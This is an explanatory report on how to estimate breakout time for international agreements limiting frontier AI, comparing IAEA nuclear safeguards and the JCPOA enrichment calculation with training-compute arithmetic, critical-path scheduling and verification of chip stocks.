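# Measuring Latent Frontier AI Capability and Breakout Time for International Agreements

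## What would breakout time mean for AI?

Breakout time is how long a state or company would need to build a prohibited AI model, from the decision to build it to a working model. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In AI, it applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. No international agreement limits these models yet, but researchers estimate breakout times because negotiators would need to know how much warning a given limit would give them.

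Suppose that the United States and China have signed an agreement of this kind. Both have stopped training models above an agreed size and declared where their chips are, and inspectors visit the data centres. Two years later, one government secretly decides to exceed the limit. It has engineers who built the last generation of models, some undeclared chips, and many declared chips that are serving customers. How long would it take to get a forbidden model running, and would the other government find out in time to respond? *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes similar futures, in which slowing down gives both sides time for safety work but each needs proof that the other has slowed down too.

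Latent capability is the means to build a frontier model, whether or not the holder intends to build one. A violator already has it the day before deciding to break a treaty, and a company that has never considered breaking one may also have plenty. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an AI lab uses the same chips to serve customers, make models stronger, and do safety research. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to make models stronger, 5% for safety research, and 45% to serve customers. If the lab pauses research, it still has all of those chips.

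Estimating breakout time from latent capability requires specifying who the actor is, what it starts with, which model counts as breakout, and whether it works openly or in secret. Each of these can change the estimate a lot, so a figure quoted without them means very little.

Breakout time would depend on which actor is trying to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest actor to need a couple of years if the two countries paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

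The starting point also matters because a country with data centres already running would not have to spend months building them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside an agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit but is only starting to build the facilities to house them. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve.

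Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so under their draft the end point of breakout would be a run that exceeds this limit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. A violator could therefore reach the end point by repeating something a company has already done. Other writers have in mind an end point that nobody has reached, such as superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

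A covert breakout would be slower than an open one because it could use only undeclared chips. A government that breaks out openly can use every data centre it controls, though the whole world will know. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for a US-China deal, inspectors would track down existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the proposal, reports that the planners think they could trace 98.5% of them. If a state kept the remaining 1.5% of its chips hidden, an open breakout would have about 67 times as many chips as a covert one.

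### Making a frontier model

A frontier developer first needs at least thousands of specialised chips, in a data centre with the power to run them and a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this unit to estimate chip smuggling into China.

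Next, developers gather enormous amounts of training data (text, code and images), remove duplicates and low-quality data, and add material written specifically for training, including problems whose answers a computer can check.

Then they pre-train the model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights that start out more or less random. A program feeds in a passage, the model predicts what comes next, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely, repeating this over trillions of words. Today's large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and a large pre-training run can occupy a data centre for weeks or months.

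Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it scored tasks, such as writing a program that must pass tests, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Current models get much of their skill at long, multi-step tasks from this stage.

During testing, developers measure what the model can do, look for faults, and often return to an earlier stage of development to fix them. A covert project in a hurry could skip the safety tests, but it would still need to check whether the model works.

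The last step is to run the model, usually in many copies at once. Breakout time, as defined, ends when the model works, which is too early for some purposes. A government that wants the work of a hundred thousand programmers needs enough chips to run a hundred thousand copies. It can use the training chips for this once they are free.

The stages overlap, and they all depend on research, in which a team runs many smaller experiments to learn which data, settings and training methods are worth using in a full-sized run. Anyone who obtains a copy of the finished weights can skip most of the stages, because they can already run the model and modify it.

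An H100 can perform at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. At that rate, one chip would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen chips would need two years. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum rate, so they would take longer. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An actor with a thousand chips could do a 10²⁴ FLOP run in weeks.

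Estimates of latent capability usually begin with this kind of counting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains why. Frontier training requires large amounts of computing power, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Big clusters are physical, so outsiders can detect, count and withhold them, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and methods are much harder to track because they are easier to copy.

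### Reproduction and advance

Reproduction means using largely known methods to build a model as capable as one that already exists. A team trying to match DeepSeek-R1 today, for example, would know that the goal is reachable and roughly how much computing power is enough, and it could read DeepSeek's account of the method. An advance is a model more capable than any before it. A team trying to build the first AI that can do all AI research without human help has no known method to follow. It may spend a year on an approach that fails, and it cannot know beforehand how large the final training run must be.

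People who quote a breakout time in months are mostly talking about how long it would take to reproduce an existing capability. Scher and colleagues' six months is the time a Chinese company would need to reach a level that American companies had already reached. Finke uses a similar number, an American lead of around seven months, but this is a gap between two sides that are both still advancing, so it can't be read directly as a breakout time.

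Gan explains why a follower slows down as it catches up with a leader that has stopped. The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up what the leader has learned, and as the gap closes, there is less left to pick up. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to reach a leader that has halted, and calculates that the follower must initially have been getting about 81% of its progress from the leader. The result is sensitive to the size of the lead. In a simpler version of the calculation, with the same twelve months, a four-month lead implies 94% and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Nobody has measured this share directly.

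*Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' calculation that a state which hid 1.5% of its computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve their successors at a runaway pace. This figure and the six months estimated by Scher and colleagues could both be right, because the first is for an advance and the second is for a reproduction. But the estimates also assume different supplies of chips, a small hidden stock in the first and a company's whole fleet in the second, so we can't use the gap between them to work out how much longer an advance takes than a reproduction.

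Gan's scenario gives a cleaner comparison because the actor and its resources stay the same. Two countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower cheats from the first day while the leader complies for the full term. The follower catches up with the paused frontier after twelve months. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts at month 36 and reaches the end of the race, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower has still not reached that point, although it pulled ahead more than two years earlier. The model is illustrative and does not forecast anything about real countries, but it shows how the same violator can reproduce existing capabilities quickly and advance beyond them slowly.

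Which of the two matters depends on what the parties fear. If a country could do serious damage with a temporary lead, say by breaking into its rival's networks, the twelve months matter. If only reaching the final milestone first matters, the follower's cheating in this scenario would not be decisive, as Gan acknowledges. The height of the cap also matters, because a cap below the current frontier, like that of Scher and colleagues, means every violator can reproduce capabilities that already exist. The leading country can break out of a cap set at the frontier only by making an advance.

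### The timing test

An agreement gives enough warning if

**detection time + response time < breakout time.**

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other side has convincing evidence of it. Response time runs from that evidence to an answer that removes the violator's advantage. In Gan's version, the leader answers by restarting its own programme, which it must do before the follower catches up. The idea is old in arms control. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment, written for the START negotiations on strategic nuclear weapons, that treated collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

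Suppose breakout takes twelve months and the response takes four. If the evidence takes five months to become convincing, the response is complete three months before breakout, but if it takes nine months, the response is a month too late. The detection time includes any months that governments spend arguing over what a suspicious satellite photograph shows before they agree to act.

Breakout time starts when a government decides to break out, but detection time starts only when it violates the agreement. A careful government will do as much as it lawfully can in between. It might spend five months hiring people, preparing data and designing the training run before doing anything prohibited. The other side would then have only seven of the twelve months to detect the violation and respond, so an agreement that had three months to spare would fall two months short. Anyone applying the test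 therefore has to subtract this preparation from the breakout time, and has to use the short end of the estimate. If breakout might take anywhere from six months to two years, a system that needs a year to detect and respond offers no assurance.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories wanted the capacity to slow down, which they believe the world lacks,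 rather than an immediate slowdown.

They worried that AI systems would soon take over designing their own successors. IFP, an American think tank, examined the case in a 2026 report. It found evidence that companies are moving quickly towards this, and cited a forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It considered the likely effects much less well understood, and "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. This trend matters for breakout time because a violator whose models can do research needs fewer people and may need less time to make an advance.

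In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Negotiators could build on the full draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and on Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability.

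## How is breakout time estimated for nuclear weapons?

Analysts estimate nuclear breakout time from the uranium or plutonium a country already has and the machines it could use to process that material. They focus on the material because it is usually the hardest part of a first bomb to obtain, and because inspectors can count the equipment needed to produce it.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bomb-makers want about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it once the fuel comes out.

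### The IAEA's measures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the measures it uses to decide what to check and how often.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is more than would end up in the weapon.

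Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the country did all its preparation before touching the material, including building the necessary facilities, testing its processes on substitute materials and making all the non-nuclear parts. The timing test in the previous section requires the same cautious assumption.

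Timeliness goals set how often inspectors should check that nobody has suddenly removed a significant quantity. The 2022 glossary describes these goals without giving numbers, so the numbers below come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
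| The same, in compounds or unused fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals look too slow for the most dangerous materials. A country that took highly enriched uranium metal the day after a monthly inspection could make finished weapon parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* examines the IAEA's older guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Monthly inspections don't meet that standard for the materials in the first two rows.

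Detection probability is the chance that an inspection would reveal a diversion of a given size. Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they choose a sample large enough to give the probability they want. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers and a country has to empty ten of them to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who open seven at random have a 53% chance of finding at least one empty container. They have to open twenty to reach 90%. The country can make detection harder by taking a little from many containers, or by borrowing material from another site while the inspectors are there.

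### Listing the routes to a bomb

These measures each describe a single material, but a country may have several ways to get a bomb, so the IAEA carries out an acquisition path analysis for each country whose whole nuclear programme it safeguards. Its analysts gather what they know about the country's facilities and list every technically plausible route to one significant quantity in metal form. They then break each route into steps and estimate how long the steps would take. In one of the glossary's examples, a country diverts used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site.

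The analysis leaves out whether the country wants a bomb, so it measures latent capability in the sense used here. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* proposes a more complicated version, which models a country's programme as a network and uses it to rank all the plausible routes. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool for this, developed by staff of the IAEA and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

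The fastest route determines the breakout time, but inspectors have to watch the slower ones too. A country might be able to openly enrich its declared uranium to weapons grade in six months, or spend four years on a secret plant. If it expects other countries to bomb the declared plant within weeks, the secret plant is the better choice.

The time estimates are also much less certain than the rest of the analysis, because inspectors can count centrifuges but have to guess how long a country's engineers would take to get an unfamiliar process working.

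### A worked example: the 2015 Iran deal

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration had estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year. The most important limits for breakout time were 5,060 centrifuges of an old type, the IR-1, and a stock of 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

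The usual way to check whether such limits give a year is to count separative work, which measures the effort of enrichment. A plant splits its feed into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails, and the work in separative work units (SWU) is

**SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).**

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

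The target is 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment means 27.8 kg of uranium. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), so the whole amount takes about 5,360 SWU.

Iran could save some of this work by starting with its permitted stock. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram, so the 203 kg already account for about 940 SWU. That leaves 4,420 SWU of work to do.

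An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. At that rate, the required 4,420 SWU would take 0.97 years, or a little under twelve months. Without the stock of enriched uranium, breakout would have taken fourteen months.

This calculation is simpler than the ones governments use, and its inputs are uncertain. The result is thirteen months if each centrifuge does 0.8 SWU a year, and ten and a half months if each does 1.0. Iran would have lost time rearranging its centrifuges for higher enrichment, but it could have gained time by reinstalling some of the roughly 13,000 it had put into storage under the deal.

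The limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium mattered as much as the limit on its centrifuges. With about four times the permitted stock, Iran could have fed the centrifuges only enriched uranium and left much more uranium-235 in the waste. It would then have needed only about 1,460 SWU, which the same centrifuges would have produced in under four months.

The result also depends heavily on the significant quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards* argues that the IAEA's values for it are not technically defensible. If a bomb needed only half as much uranium, the breakout time in this example would fall by more than half, to under five months, because the existing stock would cover a larger share of the work.

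Even a correct estimate of a year would cover only the time needed to enrich the uranium. A country would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape it, and assemble it with explosives and electronics into a device that works. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that this would take Iran several more months. The estimate also leaves out secret plants, which the JCPOA addressed through separate rules for inspections and for monitoring centrifuge production.

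### What happened to the estimate

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran started exceeding the limits a year later, and in 2021 it began enriching to 20% and then to 60%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks in July 2024. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week.

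Iran had also installed more and better centrifuges, but its stock of enriched uranium alone could account for most of this drop in breakout time. A country that starts with uranium enriched to 60% needs about 49 kg of it and about 60 SWU to make a significant quantity at 90%. This is about 1% of the enrichment work needed when starting from natural uranium. Even the centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed could do this work in about five days, plus the time to rearrange them and fill them with gas.

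In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). At that point Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

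The IAEA still cannot account for the uranium. In November 2026 it told its member states that it had inspected only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement, quoted by Murphy, that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record, from inspections, seals and cameras, of where material is and whether anyone has moved it. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening further attacks.

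No inspector has ever seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, believed in March that much of the 60% uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency had noticed worrying activity there in early February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

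The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production earlier, after Iran removed the agency's cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) does not think it can restore the missing production record, so Iran could have centrifuges in storage that nobody outside the country has counted.

An outside analyst repeating the JCPOA calculation today would not know Iran's uranium stock or its enrichment capacity. If Iran can access its 60% uranium and has a hidden enrichment plant with a tenth of the capacity that the JCPOA allowed, it would need about seven weeks to produce one significant quantity. If it has no working plant, it would first have to build one.

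Press estimates are correspondingly vague. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the remaining 60% enriched uranium might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Experts told Ynet's Hebrew edition that Iran could build a bomb in under a year. That estimate is for a finished bomb, while the twelve days estimated in 2023 covered only the uranium, so comparing the two does not show that the strikes delayed Iran by most of a year.

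### Comparing countries

Political scientists have tried to measure nuclear latency across many countries to find out whether it predicts which ones will build a bomb. In an influential index, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) gave each country a point for each of seven resources, including uranium deposits, enough electricity, the ability to make nitric acid, and several kinds of specialist. Technological capability and security threats both helped predict which countries started weapons programmes. Explaining which countries ended up with weapons also required accounting for economic strength and domestic politics.

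The index is crude because it gives nitric acid the same weight as nuclear engineers, and many industrial countries score high without having any way to enrich uranium. *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Bradley Smith and William Spaniel, 2020) later used a statistical model to estimate how much each activity reveals about a country's nuclear proficiency, instead of weighting them all equally.

In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach took a narrower approach, recording every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find between 1939 and 2012 and treating a country as latent if it had one. This is much more useful for estimating breakout time, since these plants make the material for a bomb. But the data also count small laboratories as plants, and include secret plants only after someone discovers them.

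About thirty countries have had such a plant, but only ten have ever built nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and Brazil are among those that had a plant and built no weapons. Some of the link between plants and bombs exists because governments that have already decided to build a bomb then build a plant to make it. None of these measures estimates how long a country would need to build a bomb. They can show that Japan is closer to one than Portugal, but not whether Japan would need six months or three years.

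An AI index built from chips, electricity and researchers would have the same weakness, and there would be less evidence to test it against. Jo and Gartzke could check their scores against decades of actual weapons programmes, but no country has yet broken out of an AI agreement.

### Which parts carry over to AI

Acquisition path analysis is the easiest method to apply to AI, because it needs only a list of routes and an estimate of how long each would take. For AI, the routes would include training a model on one's own chips or on chips rented from a cloud company, stealing a finished model, and improving a model that anyone can download. As with nuclear weapons, breakout time depends on the fastest route.

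The enrichment calculation also has a close counterpart in AI. AI chips are more like centrifuges than the enriched uranium they are often compared to, because they do the work and aren't used up by it. FLOP correspond to separative work, and the speed of the chips corresponds to SWU per year. If chips run at 40% of their maximum rate in training, an actor with eighty unmonitored H100s would need a year to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Like the JCPOA calculation, this covers only the main industrial step, in this case a single training run from scratch.

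By the same arithmetic, inspections on the nuclear schedule would be too slow. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take three days, so a monthly visit could easily miss it. Inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously, or records they can check afterwards. Daley (2026) suggests in *Proving the Negative* that an agreement could compel data centres to produce logs of their use. Logs would still reveal a three-day run only after it had finished.

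Model weights are the closest AI equivalent to a stock of enriched uranium, because they contain work already done. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, if a permitted model is only slightly below the prohibited level, a violator may need little further work, in which case limits on chips would cause little delay. The remaining work for uranium can be calculated with a formula, but how to estimate it for AI is an open question.

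The JCPOA's limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium has no good equivalent in AI because model weights can be copied. The IAEA can keep accounts of uranium because a kilogram that leaves one store must be somewhere else. But a thief can copy a model without removing the original, and a government that deletes its weights in front of inspectors may have another copy.

AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's 25 kg is a convention that critics dispute, but physics determines how much uranium a given bomb needs, and that amount doesn't change over time. The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, and AI that helps with research could make it fall faster. Two models trained with the same FLOP can also differ greatly in capability. An agreement could still set a number, as Scher and colleagues did, but it would have to keep revising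 it.

AI negotiators would also start with much worse records. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the deal, and the IAEA had been counting them for years. Companies have bought millions of AI chips with no inspector keeping track. An AI agreement would therefore begin roughly where the IAEA has been with Iran's centrifuges since 2022, without a continuous record of where the machines went.

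Limits on chips would also cost countries more than limits on centrifuges. Iran could accept fewer centrifuges without losing electricity, since the Bushehr reactor runs on Russian uranium. Chips earn money and do useful work every day, so governments would be reluctant to give them up and would probably want to keep them running under supervision. A violator could then seize and redirect any of the supervised data centres.

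The nuclear and AI cases also differ politically. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, distinguishes the IAEA's work, which checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, from arms control, in which governments verify limits they have agreed with each other. Panda finds that writers on AI often switch between the two without noticing. JCPOA-style breakout estimates fit the IAEA's work, in which one country without a bomb accepts limits and others monitor it. An agreement between the United States and China would restrict both, so each government would need to estimate the other's breakout time while disclosing enough about its own chips and models for the other to do the same.

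Daley calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, and a small advantage made little difference. If a lead in AI could become permanent, a government might be much less willing to tolerate uncertainty about its rival.

How much uncertainty to tolerate is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle the disagreement, because each number reflected how much undetected cheating a government was prepared to risk. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The JCPOA's twelve-month breakout time was also a political choice, as any breakout time set in an AI agreement would be.

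## How is the time to a frontier model calculated?

The time to a frontier model is the duration of the slowest chain of tasks leading to it. To find this chain, an analyst lists the tasks, estimates how long each would take, and works out which ones have to finish before others can start. Planners have scheduled large construction projects this way since the 1950s, and they call the slowest chain the critical path. The JCPOA calculation timed a single task, enrichment. In AI, the training run is the easiest task to time, but other tasks may take longer.

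### Finding the slowest chain

A hypothetical government has bought 500,000 H100s but has nowhere to put them and hardly any engineers. The durations in this table are illustrative.

| Task | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Install chips and power | the decision | 6 |
| Assemble a team and data | the decision | 4 |
| Run experiments on a small rented cluster | team and data | 5 |
| Pre-train the model | chips and power; experiments | 2 |
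| Refine it with reinforcement learning | pre-training | 2 |
| Test it and fix faults | reinforcement learning | 1 |

The durations add up to 20 months, but the project takes 14, because builders can install the chips while the team forms and runs its experiments. The chips are ready after six months and then sit idle for three, until the experiments are done.

Finishing the data centre in three months instead of six would save no time. Shortening the experiments by two months would save two months, but shortening them by four would save only three, because the team would then be waiting for the data centre. Likewise, a treaty rule that delayed this government's power supply by two months would add nothing to its breakout time.

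A company that already has the data centre, the team and tested methods can start at pre-training, so it needs five months to produce a frontier model. Inspectors may also get only five months' warning of the government's project if the nine months of preparation before pre-training are lawful.

In real projects, the stages overlap more than the table shows. Engineers can write the scored tasks for reinforcement learning before there is a model to attempt them, and testers can examine early copies while training continues. But each adjustment to a model's weights builds on the previous one, so developers can't do the second half of a training run at the same time as the first.

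Experiments are also partly sequential. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a training run the US government could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips. They warn that such a large jump in scale normally requires a series of intermediate experiments and "derisking runs", which take time no matter how many chips are available. They suggest this may partly explain why training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort than expected.

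### Timing the training run

The length of the run itself comes from one formula:

**days = training FLOP / (chips × maximum FLOP per chip per day × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum rate that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.46×10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 of them therefore takes

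**10²⁷ / (100,000 × 3.46×10¹⁹) ≈ 290 days.**

On 500,000 chips it takes 58 days.

Berg and Ho also assume 40%, but this may be optimistic for a less experienced team or worse equipment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. In that range, the run on 100,000 chips would take between eleven months and just over two years.

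The next table gives the number of days on 100,000 H100s for different targets and utilisation rates.

| Training FLOP | 20% utilisation | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 58 | 39 | 29 |
| 5×10²⁶ | 289 | 193 | 145 |
| 10²⁷ | 579 | 386 | 289 |
| 5×10²⁷ | 2,894 | 1,929 | 1,447 |

The time doubles if the target doubles, or if either utilisation or the number of chips halves. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore matters most, and for pre-training this is the target. Utilisation might be wrong by a factor of two, but the targets in the table differ by a factor of fifty, and people disagree about which of them would produce a model dangerous enough to prohibit.

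The calculated time also depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a team that could train entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would halve every figure in the table. Berg and Ho's headline estimate of 2×10²⁹ FLOP relies on this doubling. For the 27 million H100-equivalents and 100-day run they assume, the formula gives 9×10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.9×10²⁹ in 8-bit.

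Reinforcement learning is harder to time. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts at tasks, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than learning from it. Denain and Wu's article gives utilisation as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, so outside estimates remain uncertain.

This matters a lot for a target stated in FLOP. Suppose that a fifth of the 10²⁷ FLOP is used for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest for pre-training at 40%. On 100,000 chips, each stage takes about 231 days, so the whole run lasts 463 days. The same FLOP total would take 289 days if the whole run had 40% utilisation.

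A project can finish sooner by starting before all its chips have arrived. Epoch AI believes developers can add chips mid-run, with some engineering effort. Suppose 100,000 H100s are ready on the first day and another 100,000 arrive every 30 days. If the team waits until it has 500,000, it starts on day 120 and finishes a 10²⁷ FLOP training run on day 178. If it starts at once and adds each batch as it arrives, it finishes on day 117, before the fifth batch arrives.

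### How long a run is worth continuing

The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because chips and methods improve during a run, and past some length a developer would do better to start later with the improved chips and methods.

A simple version of this argument reproduces Epoch AI's estimate of the limit. Suppose that progress makes a day of training more valuable at a continuous rate *g* per year. A developer who starts *L* years before a fixed deadline gets a result proportional to *L*·e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, Epoch AI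 puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

By this standard, the 290-day run is slightly too long, and a commercial developer would probably look for more chips. But a covert project that can't buy new chips benefits only from better methods, so its limit is 1/ln 3 years, or about eleven months. If an agreement also slowed research, so that methods improved only twofold a year, the limit would be seventeen months. An analyst shouldn't assume that a violator with few chips would give up on a run just because a company would.

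### What current models need

A 10²⁷ FLOP training run would use about twice as much compute as the largest run in Epoch AI's public estimates, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Many of the best models of 2026 used much less training compute than Grok 4. Most of the Claude models released this year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic statements quoted by backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. They include models that advanced the frontier. As a reply in the thread points out, the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

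At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s and 290 days on 10,000. backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, particularly Plan A, whose planners reasoned that publishing better methods would be safe if every cluster big enough to exploit them was supervised. The worry is justified for the final run. However, Anthropic needed 10²⁶ FLOP with its own data and methods, after years of experiments, and a team without these would need more.

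Most companies don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it. For some Chinese models, Epoch AI has estimated it from benchmark scores. This method assumes that equally capable models took about the same compute to train, so it would overestimate the compute used by a company with unusually efficient methods, and therefore the breakout time.

Forecasts that predate these disclosures were higher. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company would complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4×10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. A run of the second size may have happened unannounced, but Anthropic's figures show that a company could reach the frontier in 2026 with a fortieth of that compute.

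Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this compute goes to reinforcement learning. Dean's "best guess" was that it and other post-training would take 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026. These percentages are shares of chip time, and the shares of FLOP would be smaller because of the lower utilisation.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning contributes a lot to capability. Companies measure the result of pre-training by the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. This measure does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain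 came from reinforcement learning. An estimate that covered only pre-training would therefore end well before the model was as capable as o3.

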